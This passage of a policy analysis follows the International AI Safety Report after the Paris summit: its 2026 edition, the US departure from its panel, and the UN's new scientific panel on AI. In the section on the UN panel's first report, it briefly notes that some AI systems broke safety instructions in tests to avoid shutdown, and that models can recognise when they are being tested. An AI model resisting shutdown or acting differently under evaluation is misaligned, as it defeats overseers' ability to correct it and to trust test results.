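Before the Paris summit opened, Britain had promised to keep the secretariat until governments agreed on a long-term home, with Bengio as chair for 2025. The summit could have added to this only by choosing that home, funding it or setting a date for the next edition.

Britain does not seem to have expected this. In its launch announcement, the UK government said that talks under the UN's Global Digital Compact and in the network of AI safety institutes would inform the choice of a home for the report, and it left room for "other forums". It did not list the summit that would open twelve days later, although the rest of the announcement presented the report as preparation for it.

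### What Paris left open

The summit made no known decision on who would host, fund or chair the report, or on its next edition. The closest thing to a commitment that week was the OECD's offer, at a side event, to contribute to future editions. Clara Chappaz, the French minister for AI, had said at the launch that the work should continue in the long term, but her government did not get the countries meeting in Paris to endorse this jointly.

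Britain did reach some agreement with other governments, though it is unclear when. The UK government's publication page, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), says that Britain "has agreed with participating countries" to keep the secretariat, and that Bengio would chair for 2025. Britain's launch announcement of 29 January described the same arrangement without mentioning any agreement. The publication page refers to the Paris summit in the past tense, so somebody edited it after the summit, but the sentence about the agreement could have been written before or after.

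Work on the report continued despite the silence in Paris. According to the contributor list in the 2026 edition (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), the planning phase ran from February to July 2025, beginning in the month of the summit. By 4 July, the British government had promised on its page about Bengio's advisory panel that a second publication would build on the first.

Bengio's panel had also survived. Its membership list, updated the same day, still had places for 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN. France and India kept the nominees they had before the summit, and Australia and the Philippines had yet to name anyone. Abby Warren, a lawyer at the Department of Commerce, had replaced Saif Khan as the American nominee. Donald Trump's administration almost certainly chose her, since Khan was still the nominee when the report came out, nine days after Trump took office.

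The rules for later editions were less clear. Most of the rules that the UK government published in February 2024 applied only to "the first two iterations of the first report", meaning the interim report and the January 2025 report. These included Bengio's final say over the content and the panel members' right to have a dissenting view noted. The government was supposed to review the rules before any further report. No revised version is known, and in July 2025 the government's page still described the 2024 rules as the ones the panel followed.

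In their forewords to the second edition, in 2026, Bengio and India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, both wrote that it "builds on the mandate" of the Bletchley summit. Neither mentioned Seoul or Paris. The British technology secretary had also traced the first edition's authority to Bletchley, in a letter from his department, DSIT, to a House of Commons committee. But the Bletchley summit commissioned only one report, due before the next summit. The only known commission for the second edition came from the British government, which IISD names as the sponsor.

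### Shorter updates between full editions

Bengio's team published two Key Updates before the second full edition. The first, in October 2025, covered new capabilities and their implications for several risks. The second, in November, covered safeguards and risk management.

In the foreword to the First Key Update, Bengio wrote that AI was moving "too quickly for a single yearly publication to keep pace", with significant changes sometimes arriving within weeks. He, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl made the same case in Transformer, in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. Clare and Prunkl were the lead writers of both the update and the 2026 edition.

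The update contains good evidence for this. On one set of software and reasoning tasks, the length of task that the best systems could complete half the time, measured by how long a person would need, rose in a year from 18 minutes to more than two hours. The team had also faced the problem before the Paris summit, when OpenAI's o3 results arrived late. The updates were a natural response, and the team would have needed them however the French had treated the report.

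The first update's shorter format allowed a simpler process. The update thanks five people by name for comments and feedback, while the 2026 edition lists dozens of outside reviewers. It has no foreword by a minister. Like the later 2026 edition, it states that the panel gave only technical feedback. It also states that neither the panel nor the report endorses any particular policy or form of regulation.

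The full report still followed the summit timetable. In *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, from the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, Bengio called the update a "bridge" to the full report, which he planned to publish before the next summit, in India. The UK government also remained the sponsor. The office's November announcement, *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, named it as the body that had commissioned the report and gave press contacts at both Mila and DSIT.

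### What changed in the 2026 edition

Bengio's office released the second full edition from Montreal on 3 February 2026. Britain still owned the copyright, and DSIT still handled enquiries.

| | January 2025 report | First Key Update | Second Key Update | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries on the panel | 30 | 30 | 30 | 29 |
| International bodies on the panel | EU, OECD, UN | EU, OECD, UN | EU, OECD, UN | EU, OECD, UN |
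| Secretariat staff at the British institute | 8 | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| Secretariat staff at Mila | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Subject | Risks of general-purpose AI in general | Capabilities and their implications | Safeguards and risk management | Risks at the frontier of AI |

Mila's share of the secretariat grew from two people out of ten to five out of fourteen, though the membership lists do not show who pays them. The team also moved the report to its own website, and the UK government withdrew its publication page for the first edition and directed readers to the new site. On 22 October 2025, it added a link to the new site to the interim report's page (UK government, 2024). These changes made the report look less like a British government paper, though its copyright notice still names the Crown.

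The biggest change of method in the 2026 edition was its narrower scope. It concentrates on "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and no longer covers bias, environmental impacts, privacy or copyright. It still covers labour markets and adds a section on risks to human autonomy. Bengio gave two reasons for the narrower scope in his foreword: rigorous analysis is especially useful where uncertainty is high, and a narrower report would complement other work, including that of the new UN panel.

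This was a risky choice if the aim was to interest summit hosts, because Pouget and colleagues had already warned about a narrow focus. But covering the environment had not helped the report in Paris. A team trying to please the next host would probably not have cut the subject, which suggests that the summits had little influence over the content.

The International AI Safety Report also drew on new research by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and skilled forecasters, to offer more specific scenarios and forecasts. This partly addressed the complaint that hedged findings are hard to use, because policymakers can plan for a scenario more easily than for a statement that experts disagree.

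The review became broader in some ways, with comments from about 30 civil society organisations, up from about 20 for the first edition. The informal reviewers include Roel Dobbe, who had criticised the first edition. The 18 companies that commented include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. None is a Chinese developer, although Zhipu had reviewed the first edition and China kept its seat on the panel.

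### The missing American name

On the day of publication, press reports said that the United States had declined to back the 2026 edition. Bengio confirmed this, saying that the Americans had commented on earlier versions but declined to sign the final one. The Department of Commerce did not respond to a request for comment, and the United States is not known to have explained its decision.

The panel lists support the story, since the United States is the only country on the July 2025 list that is missing from the 2026 edition. Bengio's website gives the new total as 29 nations. The 2026 edition refers to "over 30 countries and international organisations", which is correct because 29 countries and three international bodies make 32. The phrase would also be correct with the United States included, so readers could not tell from it that a country had left.

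No government signs the report, and the 2026 edition keeps a disclaimer about governments' views. The United States could, however, withhold its name from the list of countries behind the panel. This is a guess, but it may have worried that staying on the list would look like endorsement, a worry the State Department also had at Katowice. It may also have objected to a particular finding, or have been leaving international projects in general. The last explanation is the most likely, because the United States withdrew from the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January 2026.

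The practical loss was limited, since researchers at Princeton, Stanford and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology helped write the edition. But Bengio lost an official in Washington whose job was to comment on drafts and promote the findings in the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based.

The timing suggests that the Paris summit was not the cause. An American official was still on the panel almost five months after Vance's speech, and the Americans later commented on drafts.

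### From Paris to Delhi

India hosted the next summit, the AI Impact Summit, in Delhi later in February 2026. Most of what is known about the report's place there comes from statements made before the summit opened, so any comparison with Paris is provisional. The report could have reached the Delhi summit by the same four routes as the Paris summit.

Nothing the British or Indian ministers wrote for the 2026 edition commits governments to citing the report in an agreed text. Bengio told Transformer that he did not expect "actual international treaties" from the Delhi summit, but thought that such summits help countries coordinate informally. If he is right, a sentence in the final declaration is a poor measure of a summit's value, though it is the easiest one to check.

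Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, wrote in his foreword that the Delhi summit was where "this Report will be showcased". This was more specific than the launch announcement, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), which said the findings "will inform discussions" there. The British had made nearly the same promise before Paris, where the report was presented in a talk at a scientific conference and at several side events. Their publication page now records that the report "was presented at the AI Action Summit", but although it was presented that week, no session on it is known to have taken place in the official forum or plenary. The Delhi showcase could also turn out to be held outside the main sessions.

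Vaishnaw's foreword is the best evidence that the Indian hosts engaged with the report. He picked out model testing, thresholds for dangerous capabilities and "if-then" commitments, in which a company promises specific safeguards if its model reaches a certain capability. He also wrote that the world's frameworks for managing AI risk were "still immature", which repeats one of the report's main findings. None of the six main speakers in Paris is known to have said anything comparable. Ministers in Seoul had wanted proposals on thresholds before the Paris summit, but the Paris statement left thresholds out.

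But a minister has every reason to discuss a report when he writes its foreword. Chappaz had co-signed the foreword to the first edition, and the French still left the report out of the Paris statement. India had co-chaired that summit and signed the statement too. Vaishnaw also linked safety to inclusion and to fair access to data and computing power, much as Modi had in Paris, so the Indian government had not replaced its own priorities with Bengio's.

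The fourth route is the mandate. The Delhi summit is not known to have decided on a permanent home, a budget or a third edition for the report, and in this respect it looks like the Paris summit.

### Who runs the report now

As of early October 2026, the report still operates under the temporary arrangement that Britain announced in January 2025, and no agreement on a long-term home is known. The secretariat is based in Britain's AI Security Institute, and Mila supplies about a third of the staff named in the 2026 edition. No known British document gives the budget.

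Britain had announced Bengio as chair for 2025 only. He also chaired the 2026 edition, though there is no known announcement of a new term. He now also co-chairs the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, according to the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). No date or chair is known for a third edition.

The British government has also reorganised. On 4 September, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee sent *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) to Narayan, addressing him at the Cabinet Office and at a department covering business, innovation, science and trade. DSIT, whose address the 2026 edition gives for enquiries, therefore seems to have become part of a larger department. This need not affect the secretariat, but it shows how much the report depends on one government's decisions.

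### Who uses it officially

Governments mostly use the report by recommending or quoting it. The Australian government, for example, presents the edition by Bengio and his colleagues on a web page updated in June 2026. It also names the country's panel member, Liming Zhu of the national science agency, who filled the seat that had been vacant the previous July. The government repeats there that the report makes no specific policy recommendations, and it announces no Australian policy based on the report on that page.

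A member of the House of Lords told the chamber about the 2026 edition on the day it came out, according to Westminster Brief. The previous speaker had described Britain's international work on AI risk, naming the G7, the G20, the OECD, the UN and the Council of Europe. He or she did not mention the report, although Britain had paid for its secretariat and was publishing the new edition that day.

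In Kenya, which also has a seat on the panel, The Standard's *AI outpaces regulation as risks grow, report warns* covered a launch at Daystar University. Such events spread the findings well beyond the summits, but they don't commit governments to anything.

No known law, court ruling or company safety framework treats the report as binding. The 2026 edition records that 12 companies published or updated frameworks for managing frontier risks in 2025, and that a few jurisdictions had begun to turn such practices into legal requirements. It gives no example of a company or legislature taking a definition, threshold or finding from the report, so it does not show that the report influenced these developments.

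### Did Paris weaken the mandate?

The report's formal arrangements barely changed after the summit. The same government commissioned it, the same institute ran its secretariat, and the same person chaired it. Planning for the next edition began within weeks.

A sentence in the Paris statement welcoming the report and asking for another edition would have given the work a second mandate from many governments. It would not have bound the United States, the one country that later left the panel, because the United States, like Britain, did not sign the statement. The sentence might still have made leaving harder, but ministers at Seoul, including the American one, had already resolved to advance future reports, and the United States left anyway under a new administration. The other countries on the panel stayed without such a sentence.

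More seriously, governments missed a chance in Paris to share the work on the report. Their leaders could have offered to host it or pay for part of it, and twenty months later it still has no permanent home. Britain shares the blame with France. It had told everyone that other bodies would discuss a home for the report, and it is not known to have asked the summit for a decision.

Some evidence suggests that Paris pushed safety research away from the summits. Singapore's government held its own conference on AI safety in April 2025 instead of waiting for the summit in India. Davies reports in *There is a global consensus for AI safety despite Paris Summit backlash* that the conference drew people from the leading AI companies and from 11 countries, including the United States and China. Max Tegmark, who contributed to the resulting paper on research priorities, saw the meeting partly as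 an answer to Paris, which he said had left "a misimpression that people don't agree about AI safety".

The International AI Safety Report moved only slightly in that direction. It gained its own website, a more visible office in Montreal and updates between summits. But Bengio still published the full edition just before a summit, with a foreword by the host's minister, as he had the year before. He attributed the changes to AI's rapid progress and the arrival of the UN panel, and neither he nor his lead writers are known to have blamed Paris. The report still depends far more on Britain than on any summit, since no other government has promised to take over if Britain stops supporting it.

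## The United Nations scientific panel and the report's authority

The Paris statement left out the International AI Safety Report, which Britain had published thirteen days earlier. In the same statement, governments reaffirmed their commitment to a UN scientific panel that had no members or terms of reference. They had made that commitment before the summit and had reasons for it that did not depend on what they thought of Bengio's work, so they may not have been deliberately choosing the panel over the report.

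### A commitment from September 2024

A high-level advisory body to the UN secretary-general first recommended the panel, according to Minkara on a page of the UN's information centre in Washington. On 22 September 2024, the General Assembly decided to establish a scientific panel on AI and to start a recurring meeting, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It did so in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital policy annexed to the Pact for the Future. The Paris text repeated this decision less than five months later. In the version that the Council of the European Union circulated, it added that governments should align their work on AI governance, "ensuring complementarity and avoiding duplication".

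France's main argument for the UN was that other AI initiatives left out many countries. In the summit's press kit, the French government wrote that only seven countries belonged to all the major international AI initiatives, while 119 belonged to none. France was one of the seven. The organisers called the existing set of parallel efforts "often insufficiently inclusive", and their examples included the Bletchley summit, the G7's Hiroshima process and a pact among technology companies on deceptive AI in elections. They said they wanted to help carry out the Compact's recommendations.

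This criticism applies to the report too. Thirty countries had nominated someone to its Expert Advisory Panel, which left more than 160 UN members without a nominee. Developing countries made the same case when the General Assembly set up the UN scientific panel in August 2025. Iraq's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, called their full inclusion in shaping AI governance "key".

The summit's working group on governance also meant to produce material for further work "notably within the UN", according to Singh and Verdier, its Indian and French co-chairs. It agreed on a broad list of concerns, including five established principles: inclusive growth, human rights, transparency, accountability, and "robustness, security and safety". Its talks on making national standards and policies compatible were inconclusive. The group compiled a review of existing AI governance initiatives,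 based on what each organisation said about itself. The rapporteurs didn't publish the review because they had neither the capacity nor the legitimacy to check the claims, but they left it available to the people implementing the Compact. The co-chairs mention neither the International AI Safety Report nor the UN panel by name.

### How the General Assembly set up the panel

Governments took eleven months to turn the Compact's decision into a working mandate. Negotiators had reached a fourth revision by 17 July 2025, as the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025) shows. The Assembly adopted the final text on 26 August as resolution 79/325.

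Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the panel has 40 members who serve for three years in a personal capacity. They review existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, and publish one summary report a year, plus shorter thematic briefs when they see fit. Like Bengio's team, they may inform policy but not prescribe it. Their mandate excludes military AI.

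The secretary-general runs an open call for candidates and proposes the members, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two members may share a nationality or employer, UN staff cannot serve, and candidates must disclose conflicts of interest. The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. The co-chairs can brief the Assembly up to twice a year, and the panel presents its annual report at the Global Dialogue.

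The resolution passed by consensus, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The United States insisted on a recorded vote the same morning on a resolution about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, but did not request one on the AI resolution. Mishra and Manger (2025), in *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part*, welcomed the outcome as a "timely and substantive step" at a time when governments rarely agree.

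The consensus lasted less than six months. The secretary-general chose 40 names from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. When the Assembly met to appoint them on 12 February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote. Its delegate registered a "strong objection" to the panel "as currently constituted" and called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". As at Katowice, the United States had let a text pass and objected when it was about to have consequences. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did China and Russia, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific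 panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records that other governments supported the panel with conditions. China wanted it to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". Ukraine objected to the Russian nominee, who it said managed a leading state-owned bank. The British delegate asked the members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle differences of opinion, and to publish those procedures. Britain had published similar procedures for Bengio's team in February 2024.

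### The panel's first report

The members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs. The panel first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July, after a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. The full report is due in 2027.

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) covers seven areas: the science of AI, its uses in health, education and farming, its economic effects, security and the environment, human rights, child safety and governance. It gives a lot of space to unequal access. The United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters and China has 15 per cent, and AI models work well in only a small fraction of the world's more than 7,000 languages.

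They also discuss all three catastrophic risks that the Paris statement left out. They write that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes".

The panel's members treat loss of control as a growing risk. Reliable ways to keep control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, and there are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents, which act with little supervision, will follow instructions. In laboratory tests, some systems have broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Models can also increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which makes a reassuring test result less informative. Much of this evidence is newer than the Paris summit, so it makes Anne Bouverot's claim of "no evidence" harder to repeat now but does not show that she was wrong about the AI of February 2025.

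On cyber attacks, they describe how advanced models found many previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers within a few weeks, including one that had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. On a standard test of reproducing known software flaws, models' success rate rose from 22.6 to 83.1 per cent in about a year.

The panel's members say much less about biological and chemical weapons. Studies show that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop and use engineered biological agents, but the members list the subject as an evidence gap because the extent of the danger remains poorly understood. They add that part of the subject falls outside their mandate, which excludes military topics.

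### How the panel used Bengio's earlier work

The panel cites the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report seven times in its main text, through two notes that both list that edition. The citations support points about what is driving progress in AI, how much society depends on developers' goodwill for assurance of safety, and how easily people can misuse open models.

The UN panel's most telling citation of the International AI Safety Report is for the term "evidence dilemma". The panel's members use the term in their executive summary and later cite the report's 2026 edition for it. They consider the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". The term is distinctive enough to show that the report influenced an official body, which nothing in the Paris statement shows. But Bengio chaired the report and co-chairs the panel, so he may have introduced the term himself.

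The panel's members do not mention the International AI Safety Report by name in their main text, even where they explain what makes the panel unique. They say only that other expert groups' assessments are valuable but limited by geography, subject or a lack of continuity. They call the panel "the first global scientific body on AI". António Guterres, the secretary-general, went further in the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026) and called it the first "global, fully independent scientific body" of its kind. The claim to be first is defensible if "global" means that every UN member state had a say in creating the panel. But a reader could easily conclude that there had been no earlier international review of AI's risks, although Bengio had already published two full ones.

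### One body or two

| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| Set up by | Britain, with the support of the countries at Bletchley | General Assembly |
| Governments' part in choosing people | Nominate the Expert Advisory Panel | Appoint all 40 members from the secretary-general's list |
| Governments approve the text | No | No |
| Subject | Risks at the frontier of AI, since 2026 | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI |
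| Guaranteed audience | None | Global Dialogue, every year |
| Staff | British AI Security Institute and Mila | UN staff |
| From commission to first publication | About six months | 21 months, counted from the Compact |

Legitimacy is the best argument for relying on the UN panel alone. Its members come from 37 countries, including Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde and Saint Kitts and Nevis, and 117 governments voted to appoint them. Governments have also committed to hear the panel's annual report by giving it a fixed place on the Dialogue's agenda. The International AI Safety Report was easy to ignore in Paris because governments had made no such commitment to it.

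This legitimacy is limited because governments approved the panel's members but not its text. No government has accepted the panel's findings, just as none accepted those of Bengio's report. UN backing also failed to win US support. The United States voted against the panel nine days after the 2026 edition of Bengio's report came out without the country's name. Two of the panel's members are American, but they don't speak for their government.

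The British arrangement has been faster than the UN's, though its advantage is smaller than the dates suggest. The UN took almost seventeen months after the Assembly's decision in the Compact to appoint the panel's members, but they wrote their preliminary report within about three months of their first meeting. The delay was in creating the panel, which governments don't have to repeat every year. The panel's annual cycle is still slow for AI, as Bengio found with his own report, but its thematic briefs could help in the same way as his Key Updates.

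Neither body is clearly more independent. Panel members promise, as UN experts, not to take instructions from any government, and the three people who helped them draft answered to the panel on content. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private donor, paid for or otherwise supported the work. France, which had promoted the UN route in Paris, is not on the list of donors. Bengio's team depends on one government for most of its staff, but he makes the final decisions on the text. The UN panel's members say they reached a "broad consensus" and that none of them has to endorse every point. They don't explain in the preliminary report how they settled disagreements, which the British delegate had asked about.

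The strongest reason to keep both reports is that the International AI Safety Report covers risks in more depth. The panel's preliminary report has 58 pages for everything from crop forecasts to AI toys, while the 2026 edition of the safety report has 220 pages on emerging risks alone. An official who wants to know how much AI could help somebody make a biological weapon will learn little from the UN document except that the answer is uncertain. The panel's next report may be longer, but it will still have to cover AI's opportunities and its effects on development, which many governments care about more.

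The two reviews duplicate some of each other's work. The UN panel's members write that general-purpose AI is their main topic too, and both teams summarise existing research without recommending policies. A small foreign ministry may have no one to read two long reports, and a government that dislikes one can quote the other. Bengio reduced the overlap by narrowing the 2026 edition, but both teams still cover labour markets, cyber attacks and loss of control.

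Both bodies produce annual reports written by experts. In August 2024, Pouget and colleagues proposed a two-track system that would also include a slower report written with governments' help. Nobody produces that report, which would have been the hardest for governments to disown. The Assembly also did not adopt the Oxford Martin proposal to let a council amend the panel's reports.

Keeping the report and the panel separate seems better for now, partly because neither is certain to continue. Britain could stop paying for the report's secretariat, and the Assembly may decide whether to continue the panel's terms of reference when it reviews the Compact during the session that opens in September 2027. Merging the two before then would leave governments with only one scientific review and nothing to fall back on if it ended.

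### Was the UN commitment a judgement against the report?

The evidence suggests that supporting the UN panel was compatible with supporting Bengio's report. The governments in Paris were repeating an existing promise, and the hosts did not think that one institution should do everything. They wrote in the press kit that "one single governance initiative is not the answer" and credited Bletchley with starting work on a scientific consensus. Britain itself had said that talks under the Compact would help determine the report's long-term home.

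But the commitment doesn't excuse leaving out the only review that already existed. Governments that wanted to avoid duplication had an obvious reason to mention it, and half a sentence would have been enough to ask the new panel to build on it. They named only the future body, which gave the UN's broad membership more recognition than the evidence they already had. They then waited until July 2026 for a report from their preferred institution, and it contained many of the same warnings.

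Bengio's role in both bodies is further evidence against a lasting rejection. A year after the summit, most governments voted for a list of UN panel members that included him. They voted on the whole list rather than on him personally, but his fellow members then elected him. Balaraman Ravindran, India's nominee on Bengio's advisory panel, also sits on the UN panel. Shared members make it easier for the two bodies to divide the work and less likely that they will contradict each other by accident.

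They also make agreement between the two reports less informative. If both describe loss of control as a serious risk, that is weaker evidence than if two unconnected groups had reached the same conclusion. Bengio could not simply impose his views, because the 40 members had to find a broad consensus. But a sceptical government could still reasonably ask how much the second report adds to the first.

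With Bengio as co-chair, the panel also faces the old problem of a chair whose public statements go further than the report. At the July launch, both co-chairs used stronger language than the panel had agreed on. Ressa said in the United Nations press release that the risks "to societies, to security, and to our species" were too high. Mila reported that Ressa and Bengio had said the panel left out policy recommendations to keep its work from becoming politicised. The American vote in February suggests that the United States government already saw that work as political.
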